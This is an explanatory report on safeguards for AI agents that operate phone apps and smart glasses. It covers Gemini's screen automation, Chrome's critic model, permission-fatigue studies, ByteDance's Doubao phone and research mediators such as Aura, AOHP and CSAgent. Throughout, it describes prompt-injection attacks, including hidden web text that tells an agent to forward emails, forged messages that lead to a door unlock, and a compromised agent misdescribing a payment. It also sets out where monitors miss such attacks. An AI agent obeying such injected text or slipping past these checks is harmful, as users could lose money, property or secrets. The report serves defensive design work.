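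The user also has to give permission. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, which documents the underlying framework, Android shows a permission dialog the first time an assistant tries to use an app. Only assistants preinstalled by the phone's maker can use this framework. An assistant can request up to six apps per session, and only one session can run at a time.

These limits apply to whole apps rather than to individual actions. Once a user lets Gemini use a delivery app, that permission covers reading the menu, changing the delivery address and tapping the payment button. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, states that Google designed Gemini to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task. Neither page describes a fixed list of permitted actions within an app.

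### What has shipped and what Google has announced

Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes the controls the company had built and several it planned to add. Their status in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Control | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Automation starts only when the user requests a task | In use |
| The user must allow each app | In use |
| Live view of the agent's work, with a way to stop it or take over | In use |
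| A notice on the screen that the user cannot dismiss while automation runs | Part of the current design, according to Google |
| A request for confirmation before purchases | In use |
| An Agents page in the privacy settings | Shipped in November |
| A record of which assistants used which apps in the last 24 hours | Announced, with no confirmed release |
| Safeguards against prompt injection like those in Chrome | Announced as in development |

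The Agents page came with a November update to Android, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*. In an August test version, the page's description mentioned a list of agents that could read information or act in apps, not a record of what they had done. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) also reported that the planned activity record was not yet out. The security section of Google's later post, *4 new updates in the Android 17 December release*, covers USB protection and unsecured Wi-Fi but no safeguards for agents.

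A control can also be documented before it reaches a particular phone. The help page describes a setting with three choices: always allow screen automation, ask every time, or do not allow it. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found no setting for turning the feature on and had to start a task before the permission request appeared.

Gemini starts a task only when the user asks, so it can't open a delivery app unprompted. This rule gives less protection once a task is under way, because Gemini may then read a restaurant review written to manipulate it. Google's help page warns that text inside an app could trick Gemini into placing an order without confirmation, changing a delivery address or sending a message.

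### What Gemini left to the user

Singh tried the feature in late November. Singh first asked Gemini to look for airport rides on Uber and check whether prices were unusually high. Gemini compared the available cars and reported the fares. It then added groceries to a basket in one app and repeated an old coffee order in another, after some back-and-forth. Each app required its own permission. Gemini asked Singh to review the checkout page and make the final payments.

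Siddiqui had the same experience ordering a meal on Zomato. Gemini found the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, added a free dessert, and stopped for Siddiqui to pay. If an extra item had cost money, Siddiqui's last chance to notice it would have been on the checkout page.

According to the help page, Gemini may hand control to the user when a task requires a password or payment details, or when a transaction is ready to be completed. For other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it "aims to" ask for confirmation and then acts itself. Handing over control is safer if the user has to supply something Gemini lacks, such as a card's security code. If the card is already stored in the app and one tap completes the order, the protection depends on Gemini recognising the button and not tapping it.

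Google's developer documentation describes handing control to the user as something an assistant can do, and doesn't mention any Android component that blocks payment buttons. Two successful tests therefore show how Gemini normally behaves, but not what would happen after a prompt injection. The help page lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make.

Google also makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It calls monitoring the most important protection and recommends extra care with important tasks. Monitoring is an awkward requirement for a feature that works in the background so that people can do something else. Singh watched the agent closely because it was new and fascinating, but the novelty will probably wear off after dozens of grocery orders.

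### Purchases approved in advance

Google's separate agent, Tasks in Gemini, can do more. In Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, published in November 2026, an executive describes having it compare phone chargers, find a discount code and help with the checkout through Google Pay. Users in the US can set a spending cap beforehand. Google says it designed the agent to ask before it orders, but Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste* reports that the user can also consent in advance.

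Advance consent avoids an interruption, but the user approves a purchase before knowing exactly what it will be. A spending cap is easy to enforce, but a $50 cap doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong charger for $20.

Google's help page on agentic checkout, a feature that watches for a price drop, describes a more specific confirmation request. When the price falls to the user's target, a notification leads to a page with the product, the seller, the delivery address, the payment method, and the old, new and target prices. The user must tap a button on that page before the purchase goes ahead. This interrupts the user once, when all the details are known.

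Google Wallet has also gained an Agents page that lists purchases made through Gemini. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports finding the page on the Wallet website in November. It was also in the iPhone app but not yet in the Android app. For completed purchases, the page shows the seller, amount, date and payment method, so a user can identify an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement.

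For tasks still in progress, Google Wallet's Agents page shows details such as the budget, the approved shops and whether the user has confirmed the purchase, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*. A user who opens the page in time could catch a mistake before the agent buys anything, but would have to go back to Gemini to cancel the task. Google presents the page as a way to stay in control of agents' purchases, but once a purchase is complete, the page only provides a record of it. Wallet does not handle refunds, so after a wrong purchase the user has to contact the seller or the bank.

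An order like Siddiqui's may not appear there at all, since Siddiqui paid inside Zomato and the page is limited to the US.

### A named function or a tap

*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes two ways Google lets agents use Android apps. One is screen automation, in which the agent operates the same interface that people use. The other is AppFunctions, which lets developers offer specific operations that an agent can call by name. For example, Gemini can get pictures of the user's cat from Samsung's Gallery app without opening the app and scrolling through albums.

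Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* includes this function for a to-do app:

```
createTask(
    title: String,
    dueDateTime: LocalDateTime? = null,
    location: String? = null
): Task
```

Each of the function's arguments has a type. `String` means text, and `LocalDateTime` means a date and time. The question marks mean the agent can leave out the time or place. If the user says "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM", the agent fills in the three arguments and sends the call to the app.

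A mediator that receives this call can determine that the agent is trying to create a task rather than delete one. It could also check that the date is in the future and reject a call with an invalid value. It could not make these checks if it received only the position of a tap.

The difference is greater for a payment. Suppose a banking app offered this function, which is invented for illustration:

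```
sendMoney(
    recipient: ContactId,
    amount: Money,
    note: String
): Receipt
```

A mediator could allow payments of up to $50 to family members and ask the user about the rest. It could also write the question itself from the call's arguments, such as "Send $80 to Sam Lee?", so that the agent could not word it more reassuringly. To enforce the same rule on taps, the mediator would need to read the recipient and amount from the screen, recognise the final button, and make sure nothing changed before the tap.

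An argument can have the right type and still be wrong, such as a valid date that the user didn't mean or a contact for a different Sam. The `note` argument can hold any text, including a door code that the agent has just read. Google's documentation also includes a music function whose only argument is a text `query`, which gives a mediator little more structure than the user's original sentence.

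An app can add its own checks. In Google's sample code for another version of `createTask`, the app returns an error if the agent supplies neither a title nor any content. A banking app could enforce a payment limit inside `sendMoney`, where a prompt injection aimed at the agent couldn't remove it. The mediator still relies on the app's developer, because a function called `createTask` could do more than create a task.

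With AppFunctions, the developer decides which operations to offer. Screen automation instead puts the preinstalled assistant in control and needs no special code in the app, according to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*. It is therefore available in many more apps, including those whose developers have no interest in helping agents.

AppFunctions has spread more slowly. Gemini was already using it with some calendar, notes and to-do apps in February 2026, but developers must apply to a preview programme to connect their own apps. Only registered testers can use an app's connection until Google publishes it. Other agents are more restricted, because Android gives only authorised system assistants permission to call another app's functions. That permission controls who may call a function, so a mediator would still have to judge each call.

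According to Google's help page, screen automation does not work in apps connected to Gemini, so an agent that fails a check on a function cannot try to do the same thing by tapping in the same app. Screen automation and connected apps have separate settings, so turning off screen automation does not turn off the connected apps.

### How Chrome reviews an agent's actions

Google has described the promised Android safeguards only as similar to those for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini use websites in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains how the auto browse safeguards work.

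One Gemini model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposal with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives information about the action but not the page's unfiltered content. Suppose a user wants to buy a T-shirt, and the shop's page contains hidden instructions to send the user's emails to a stranger. The planner may follow those instructions, but the critic doesn't receive them and should reject the action because sending emails has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. After a rejection, the planner gets an explanation and tries again, or returns control to the user after repeated failures.

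This separation keeps the critic from reading the attack directly, but it also limits what the critic can judge. A hostile page might lead the planner to choose a more expensive T-shirt or a dishonest seller, and adding that shirt to the basket would still fit the user's goal. The planner could also pass on some of the hostile text in the details of its proposal, for example in a proposed message. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic *directly*.

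Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use. In the full design, a separate check sorts the relevant sites into two lists, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Text from one site can flow only to sites on the second list. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the second list. Chrome also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, since an agent could otherwise leak a secret by including it in an address.

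Some confirmation requests rely on ordinary code. Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in with a stored password, which the model cannot read. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause" and ask, so this check depends partly on a model recognising the situation. Another model scans each page for prompt injection while the planner works.

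Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks succeed or how often the critic rejects harmless actions.

The design would need changes to work on a phone. Chrome can withhold an advert from an unrelated website while showing the agent the rest of the page. A screenshot of a delivery app includes the menu, customer reviews and adverts, so restricting the agent to that app would not separate trusted from untrusted text. The critic also needs a meaningful description of each action. AppFunctions supplies one, but for a tap, another component would have to produce it from the screen, and malicious content on the screen could make that description wrong.

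### How people respond to permission requests

A user can judge some things that a critic cannot, such as which Sam should get the money. But the user must read the confirmation request and have enough information to answer it. Research on Android permissions found problems with both long before phones had AI agents.

Early Android phones listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Most people would therefore have struggled to spot and refuse a dangerous app even if they had read the list.

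Asking people about each use of a permission would have given them more context, but far too many requests. To measure this for *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android on 36 volunteers' phones and recorded 27 million events, or about 750,000 per person. In interviews, at least 80% of participants said they would have prevented at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. They often objected to access at unexpected moments, so they might have accepted the same app using the same data at another time.

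Android later adopted a compromise, asking the first time an app needed a permission and remembering the answer. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues studied 131 people and found that the first answer poorly predicted what they would want in later situations. Gemini's permission for each app has a similar weakness. Someone may let Gemini use Uber to compare prices and later find that the same permission let it book a car.

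In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether users were careless, though it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are harmful. A perfectly attentive user would refuse only those five and approve 99.5%. A user who approves 93% refuses 70 requests, which could include all five harmful ones or none.

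How often people notice a harmful request is therefore more informative, and the results are worse. In 2026 experiments on HAT-Lab, a platform for studying people's trust in agents, a compromised agent tried to deceive 303 participants in everyday and professional situations, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Participants with expertise in the subject did worse in some situations. At that 8.6% rate, the owner of a home agent who received one harmful request a month would catch about one a year. The experiments were broader than a test of confirmation buttons, so people could notice a clear request to pay a stranger much more often.

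Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can work for a long programming task, where developers can often undo a bad edit, but it works less well for irreversible actions such as payments.

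### Fewer and more specific requests

Defenders of confirmation can reply that these studies mostly tested requests that were too frequent, badly timed or too vague to answer. There is good evidence that the number can be reduced. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that it cut prompts in its own use of the programming agent by 84% by running the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits access to files and network connections. Actions within those limits went ahead without a prompt. If a home agent's owner faced 120 unnecessary requests a month, the same reduction would leave about 19.

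A phone agent can use the same idea by not asking for approval on steps that are easy to undo, such as searching for a restaurant or filling a basket. Gemini's food orders come close to this. Siddiqui only had to complete the payment and did not have to approve the search, dish and portion separately. Gemini also asked for the payment at a useful time, when the basket and total were on the screen.

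An assistant could also predict the user's answer. Wijesekera and colleagues' 2017 system decided most permission requests automatically, based on the situation and each person's earlier choices, and asked the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It matched users' decisions 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as asking on first use. Those requests involved resources such as location and contacts, where past choices are a good guide to later ones. A family's previous grocery orders are less useful for predicting whether it would agree to pay a new plumber.

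Anthropic's auto mode replaces many requests to the user with a model that reviews the agent's actions. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The model may still be better than a tired user who approves everything, but its miss rate is high for payments or door locks, where the system should also ask a person.

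The design of a warning also affects what people do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users ignored 33%. In both browsers, people ignored fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The two browsers had different users and different rules for repeating a warning, so design may not explain the whole gap. But the results contradict the idea that people click through every warning, whatever its subject.

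Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then tested new designs for Chrome's certificate warning in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They made the safe choice more prominent, and nearly 30% more users stayed away from the risky site. Their attempts to make the warning easier to understand largely failed. People can therefore make a safer choice without understanding the danger much better.

An agent's confirmation request can't copy that method completely. A browser shows a warning when it has found a possible problem, so steering people towards "no" usually makes sense. A phone agent asks about every purchase, and users want nearly all of them. If the design always pushed people towards refusing, they would soon learn to resist it. A prominent warning is more useful when a mediator has found something unusual, such as a new recipient or an amount far above normal.

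Repeated requests also become less effective when they all look the same. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed people permission warnings as they installed phone apps over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. Varying the colours may delay the problem without making the question easier to answer. The HAT-Lab researchers concluded that a warning should interrupt what the person is doing and make the facts easy to check.

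A payment confirmation should show the recipient, the amount and anything that differs from what the user requested. These details should come from the app or the function's arguments, because an agent compromised by a prompt injection could describe a payment to a stranger as "your usual order". A checkout page in the delivery app meets this requirement if the user reads it, unlike a summary that the agent writes in the chat.

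Changing a delivery address should be handled the same way, even though the user isn't paying at that point. If Gemini shows only "Update delivery details?", a busy user will probably agree. Showing the old address next to the new one would make the user more likely to notice that the order is about to go to the wrong address.

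## The Doubao phone and control by the operating system

Gemini can operate only the apps on Google's list, and the user has to allow each one. The Doubao agent from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, started with much wider access. On 1 December 2025, the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with Doubao built into its operating system. A user could ask the agent to place an order or reply to a message, and it would tap through the necessary apps. Within days, several of China's most widely used apps had stopped working with it.

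The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and ZTE sold it only to developers and people in the industry, according to *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* by Lv, Li and Zheng. Business Standard's *Chinese tech firms join global race to reinvent smartphones for AI era* reports that the first 30,000 sold out quickly and the price of a used one doubled.

### A permission that covers every tap

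Android normally prevents one app from pressing buttons in another. However, a program with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can create taps and keystrokes that other apps receive as if they came from the user. Phone makers usually reserve this permission for their own system components, but ZTE gave it to Doubao.

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the component that does the tapping also has permission to read the image on the screen, capture video output that Android treats as secure, and run apps on a virtual display that the user doesn't see.

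Doubao's team told critics that this was not hacking. It said the user must authorise the assistant before it can use the permission, and that the assistant leaves payments and identity checks to the user.

The INJECT_EVENTS permission controls only whether a program may create taps. ZTE made that decision before anyone bought the phone, and it applies equally to liking a photo and transferring a month's salary. The permission cannot specify an app, button, amount or recipient. The user's authorisation doesn't add these details if the user gives it before the agent has chosen its taps. Any finer limit then depends on Doubao's own software, although a reference monitor should be separate from the program it restrains.

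The 2026 version of the Doubao phone assistant has a dedicated button with a fingerprint reader, and a user who passes the check can start a task without unlocking the phone again, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*. The fingerprint identifies who started the task, but not whether that person would approve each action the agent then takes.

### Blocked apps and a list of refusals

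On 3 December 2025, users reported that when Doubao tried to operate WeChat, the app logged them out and displayed a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat, Tencent's app for messaging, payments and many other services, said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. In their apps, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone.

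WeChat's explanation is plausible. Zou and colleagues point out that Android has no standard way for an agent to prove its identity to an app. An app that tries to stop malware by detecting automated input will therefore also detect a legitimate assistant. The app can either weaken its defences or block both the malware and the assistant.

By 19 December, ByteDance had restricted what Doubao could do in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Finance obviously calls for caution. Rewards and games raise a different problem, because they are designed for people who spend their own time on them, whereas an agent could collect coupons all night.

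ByteDance also began to negotiate. In January 2026, etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節據報已開啟豆包手機助手正式版項目，料今年次季發布新機* (2026) relayed a report that ByteDance had agreed on some common permissions with ride-hailing, food-delivery and ticketing companies. A consumer version of the assistant followed in September on a new phone, the NaviX Ultra, with the feature for operating apps still in beta. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) describes SAEP, an accompanying protocol that lets app makers set limits on screen automation.

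An app maker can use SAEP to refuse automation altogether or to prohibit specific actions, such as reading sensitive pages, entering text, changing settings, or publishing and deleting content. For the first 30 days, Doubao was in principle not to operate any app without its maker's explicit agreement. 萬 reports in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that this changed on 14 October. ByteDance is now gradually letting Doubao operate apps whose makers have not refused, depending on each app's risk. Doubao could therefore operate the app of a small developer who has never heard of SAEP.

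By that date, 155 apps had refused, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba's. A week later the number had risen to 166, and ByteDance had voluntarily restricted Doubao's use of banking, payment and credit apps, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concludes that the main question is now whether apps will allow a model to operate a phone, rather than whether the model can do it.

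SAEP is more precise than INJECT_EVENTS because it can refer to a page or a type of operation. However, it relies on ByteDance's promise to respect what app makers declare. An agent with INJECT_EVENTS could still tap in an app whose maker had forbidden it, unless another part of the phone blocked the taps. A ban on deleting content also stops deletions that the user wants, since the rule doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

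### Security or control of the customer

Banks had a security reason to block Doubao. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which created openings for fraud. A transfer request from a customer's phone is normally some evidence that the customer wants the transfer, but that evidence is weaker if an agent could have made the same taps after reading a malicious message. It may also be unclear whether the bank, the customer or ByteDance should pay for a mistake.

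Defenders of the phone saw the dispute as commercial. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Shopping apps earn money from adverts and from the order in which they list products. If an agent chooses the product, the shopper may never see the adverts or the list. ByteDance also has its own shopping and advertising businesses, so Alibaba would be giving a competitor influence over its customers' choices if it let the agent use its apps.

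The list of refusals supports both explanations. It includes banks and telephone companies, but also the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete with Doubao and have less obvious security reasons to refuse.

Some companies that refused Doubao work with other agents. Meituan, a delivery company with 11 apps on the list, is among the first testers of a system that opens WeChat's mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat) to AI, according to UDN's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, to let the phone's agent call some WeChat functions with authorisation. UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* reports that Alipay has signed an agreement with StepFun, another AI company, whose agent uses interfaces that nearly 100 partner businesses have opened to it.

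These agreements show that the companies do not object to every agent. Their motive is still unclear, because an authorised interface lets the app identify the agent and limit its actions, but also lets the company control which agents reach its customers. A better test would be whether Tencent would accept a ByteDance agent that identified itself and used the same interface as Honor's agent.

Chinese rules had not resolved the dispute by early 2026. On the day the phone launched, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee published guidelines under which agents must not imitate a user to get around an app's verification. Lv and colleagues add that dual authorisation, in which the user and the app both agree, would take time to build. In March, Sacks found no rule against other manufacturers granting INJECT_EVENTS to an agent. Industry contacts said regulators were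 watching how the phone was used before deciding how to intervene.

Some people argue that the user's consent should be enough, because the phone and the data belong to the user. This argument is reasonable for letting an agent read the user's own messages, but weaker for a bank transfer, where the bank may have to bear part of the loss. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposes a standard, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would recognise higher-risk actions and return control to the user. The standard would apply to individual actions, but it would still rely on the agent to recognise which ones are higher-risk.

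### Aura: a separate agent for each app

Three research designs would move the check into the operating system. The most ambitious is Aura, which Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua developed after studying Doubao. It replaces taps with structured requests and divides the work among several agents. A system agent interprets the user's instruction and makes a plan but cannot operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own sandboxed agent, which receives only the information it needs. All messages between agents pass through a mediator called the Agent Kernel.

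Suppose a user asks the phone to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. Aura would handle the payment roughly like this:

1. The system agent asks the email app's agent for the invoice, then asks the bank's agent to pay it.
2. The bank's agent calls a payment function. Payments are on the kernel's list of critical operations, so the kernel pauses the call.
3. The kernel checks the agent's identity card, a signed record of the most that this agent may ever do. A calculator's agent that requested the user's contacts would fail here. If the card allows the operation but the agent does not yet have permission, the kernel asks the user.
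4. The account number came from an email, so the kernel has marked it as untrusted. It cannot go into a payment until the user approves it.
5. A language model compares the payment with the user's instruction and the steps so far. It either lets the payment through or asks the user to confirm.

Critical operations also include reading contacts or precise location, writing to storage, installing apps, changing system settings and sending data over the internet. The kernel blocks any internet request to a domain not on the app agent's registered list.

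The language model would probably make most of the decision about whether to unlock a front door. The unlock command would go to the lock company's server, which would be on the approved list. The command's only argument might be "front door", which comes from the household. A forged text from Sam would influence whether the agent sends the command but need not appear in it, so checking where each argument came from might not catch the forgery.

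Aura also has an optional faster mode. After one operation of a given type passes the full check, later operations of that type in the same session go ahead while the check runs in the background. If the check finds a problem, the kernel withdraws this privilege and alerts the user. That may be acceptable for reading the calendar again, but the alert would come too late to prevent a second payment.

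The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from an existing collection, MobileSafetyBench.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 35 | 26 | 27 | 33 |
| Harmful tasks carried out, of 45 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

The comparison is uneven because Doubao operated apps through their screens, while Aura ran on a simulated device with mock interfaces and a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers did not test that model on the simulated device without the kernel, so the results don't show how much the kernel contributed. Users could expect the same speed only if real apps offered equally convenient interfaces.

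The harmful tasks also mostly test judgement about content. Ten of them involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Their failures were in the other 35, which covered ethics, offensive content, private information and bias. Aura's advantage in the table is therefore weak evidence that it protects better against attacks like the calendar invitation that started a boiler.

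Another test is closer to the case of a leaked door code. A user asked the agent to forward a memo containing a passcode and a note that the passcode must not be included. Doubao sent the memo, while Aura's language-model check blocked it. The check had a written instruction to enforce, but most secrets on a phone do not come with one. The same check also wrongly rejected a harmless operation as high-risk in one of the 35 ordinary tasks.

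### AOHP: an agent that never reads the secret

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Android Open Harness Project, an open-source version of Android that treats the agent as a distinct actor and doesn't let it see everything the user sees. It protects a door code by not showing it to the agent. The system still runs existing Android apps, which the agent can use through functions, commands, a structured description of the screen or ordinary taps.

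Before private information reaches the agent, AOHP replaces it with a placeholder that gives its type, such as a home address or payment card. The real value stays in a vault. If the agent needs to enter a card number, it calls a trusted component, which checks the policy, gets the user's approval if necessary and fills in the field without revealing the number to the agent.

AOHP also tracks where private values go. If a task copies a private value into a file or combines it with other text, the system marks the result as private too. Before private data leaves the trusted components, the system can apply a policy based on where the data came from, what the agent would use it for, where it would go, how sensitive the action is and whether the user has approved it.

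This could prevent the door-code leak without blocking every later message. The agent would see a placeholder instead of the digits, so it could not spell out the code in words. It could text "running late" without a policy check, but a message containing the placeholder would have to go through one first.

The trusted component can compare private values for the agent, but its answers can reveal those values. If it gave plain yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Is the code above 5,000?", the agent could identify any four-digit code with 14 questions. AOHP returns another placeholder when a result is still sensitive, so the protection depends on AOHP recognising that such answers are sensitive.

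Zhao and colleagues ran the OpenClaw agent on 30 tasks with real apps. Its average completion rate, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 54.44% on standard Android to 75.56% on AOHP, and the number of fully completed tasks rose from 13 to 20. The 11 tasks that it completed on both systems took about 34 minutes in total on standard Android and 19 on AOHP, where the agent used about half as many tokens. These gains come largely from better interfaces for the agent, but they give phone makers more reason to install the security system.

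The evidence on security is much more limited. The researchers built one payment app, labelled its sensitive information and ran five checks. AOHP hid the account details, allowed ordinary actions, asked for consent before payments, blocked requests outside the policy and hid private details in transaction notifications. The checks show that the mechanism works when an app describes its data correctly. They don't measure how often AOHP would miss sensitive information in an unlabelled app, where it has to rely on detection rules.

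The results also do not show how many approvals a normal day would require. One of the 30 tasks was to copy a bank's login code from a text message into a note. A user might want that done, but a cautious policy could reasonably block it or require approval first.

### CSAgent: rules for an action and its purpose

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, a design from Zhejiang University for agents on phones and computers. CSAgent treats commands, calls to an app's functions and taps on buttons all as functions for the agent to run. Before running one, the agent's software checks with a service in the operating system whether the rules allow it.

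Each rule is specific to a function and a user intent, and lists conditions that must be true. If the user asks to delete a particular file, the rule might check the file's location. If the user asks to free up space, the rule for the same delete function might instead check that a backup exists. The conditions can also include limits from the user's request, such as a maximum amount to spend.

An illustrative pair of rules for a door could work like this:

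| Function | User's intent | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock the front door | Let the owner in | The owner's phone is at the door |
| Unlock the front door | Let in an expected guest | A visit is due now, and the owner has confirmed it |

Developers write the rules before release, with help from a language model. For taps, their tools trace each button to the code it runs. VeriSafe Agent also relied on the app's code, but its rules came from the user's instruction during the task.

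Writing rules in advance gives developers time to use a stronger model and correct its mistakes. It also keeps the rules from changing between runs. When Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same function several times, the results had an average similarity of only about 0.76, where 1 means identical, even on the model's least random setting. This inconsistency is a drawback of systems like Progent, which generate a new policy for each task.

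CSAgent still uses a language model during the task to work out the user's intent, but it does so while the agent is planning, so the user waits less. Across three sets of tasks covering commands, functions and Android apps, it blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. It added an average of 6.83% to the running time and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%.

Those results depend on trusting the user's instructions, the operating system, legitimate apps and the software that runs the agent. That software has to request the check, so if an attacker took it over, it might run a function without one.

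They also trust the context values that these components supply, which is risky when a stranger can add a calendar entry, as in the attack on Gemini. The owner's confirmation would then be the only condition in the second door rule that could still stop a burglar.

### What phone makers and app makers would have to change

All three designs need changes to the operating system, but they require different amounts of work from app makers.

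| Design | Phone maker | App maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aura | Put the kernel in a protected part of the phone, verify it at every start-up and support a registry of agents | Build and register an agent, declare its permissions and internet domains, and send sensitive calls through the kernel |
| AOHP | Install the modified Android, with its vault and data tracking | Nothing to begin with, though labelling private information improves protection |
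| CSAgent | Add the service that checks functions | Write or review rules for the app and revise them when it changes |

AOHP would be the easiest for app makers to accept if they cared only about the work involved. But it doesn't settle whether an app such as WeChat must let the agent in. Zhao and colleagues say they still have to solve compatibility problems with apps that have defences against automation, so apps could block a phone running AOHP as they blocked the M153.

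Aura requires the most work, but it gives app makers more control. An app can verify which agent is making a request, so a bank could let the agent check a balance but require the customer's fingerprint for a transfer. The app also keeps its own data and decides which functions to offer. It has to share responsibility for safety, because the kernel does not receive everything inside the app's sandbox. If the system agent sends "post a comment", the app's agent may be the only one able to detect that the comment would endorse hate speech.

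Tencent's work with Honor resembles this arrangement more than Doubao's taps do, which suggests that large app makers might accept it. They would also have to accept whoever runs the registry, which in Aura would be phone and operating-system makers together with other interested companies. The registry could revoke an agent's identity card, and a company that controlled the registry could use that power against a dangerous agent or a competitor's agent.

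## Smart glasses and watches

A phone can pause a payment and show the amount and recipient on its screen, but many smart glasses have no screen. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) compares 12 recent models, six of which have no display. Their wearers have to listen to the details of an action before confirming it, perhaps while crossing a road or talking to somebody.

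Glasses also change how people tell an agent what to act on. A phone user types a product's name or taps its picture, while someone wearing glasses can look at a book and say "add this to my cart". If the camera and microphone stay on, the agent also receives images and speech unrelated to the request.

### VisionClaw: from a glance to a shopping cart

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Gemini Live, Google's model for live speech and images, and to OpenClaw, an agent with tools for email, calendars, messaging, files and web browsing. Its developers have used it to shop, save receipts, send messages and turn off lights.

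Suppose the wearer picks up a book and asks VisionClaw to add it to an Amazon cart if the reviews are good:

1. The glasses send sound and video to an app on the wearer's phone. The app reduces the video to about one frame a second and streams it, with the sound, to Gemini.
2. Gemini identifies the book and works out what the wearer wants. It has only one tool, `execute`, which takes a description of the task in ordinary words.
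3. The phone app intercepts the call and forwards it to OpenClaw, which runs on a Mac or a private server.
4. OpenClaw finds the book on Amazon, checks the rating and adds the book to the cart. The result goes back through the app to Gemini, which tells the wearer.

Liu and colleagues call the last message a spoken confirmation, but it comes after the action, so the wearer can use it to notice a mistake but not to prevent one.

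### What comes between the request and the action

Every `execute` call passes through the phone app, so a mediator could check calls there. The paper describes the app as routing the call, authenticating itself to OpenClaw with a token, and handling tasks that take too long. None of these steps involves checking whether the action is a good idea. That check would have to come from the instructions to Gemini or the user's OpenClaw setup.

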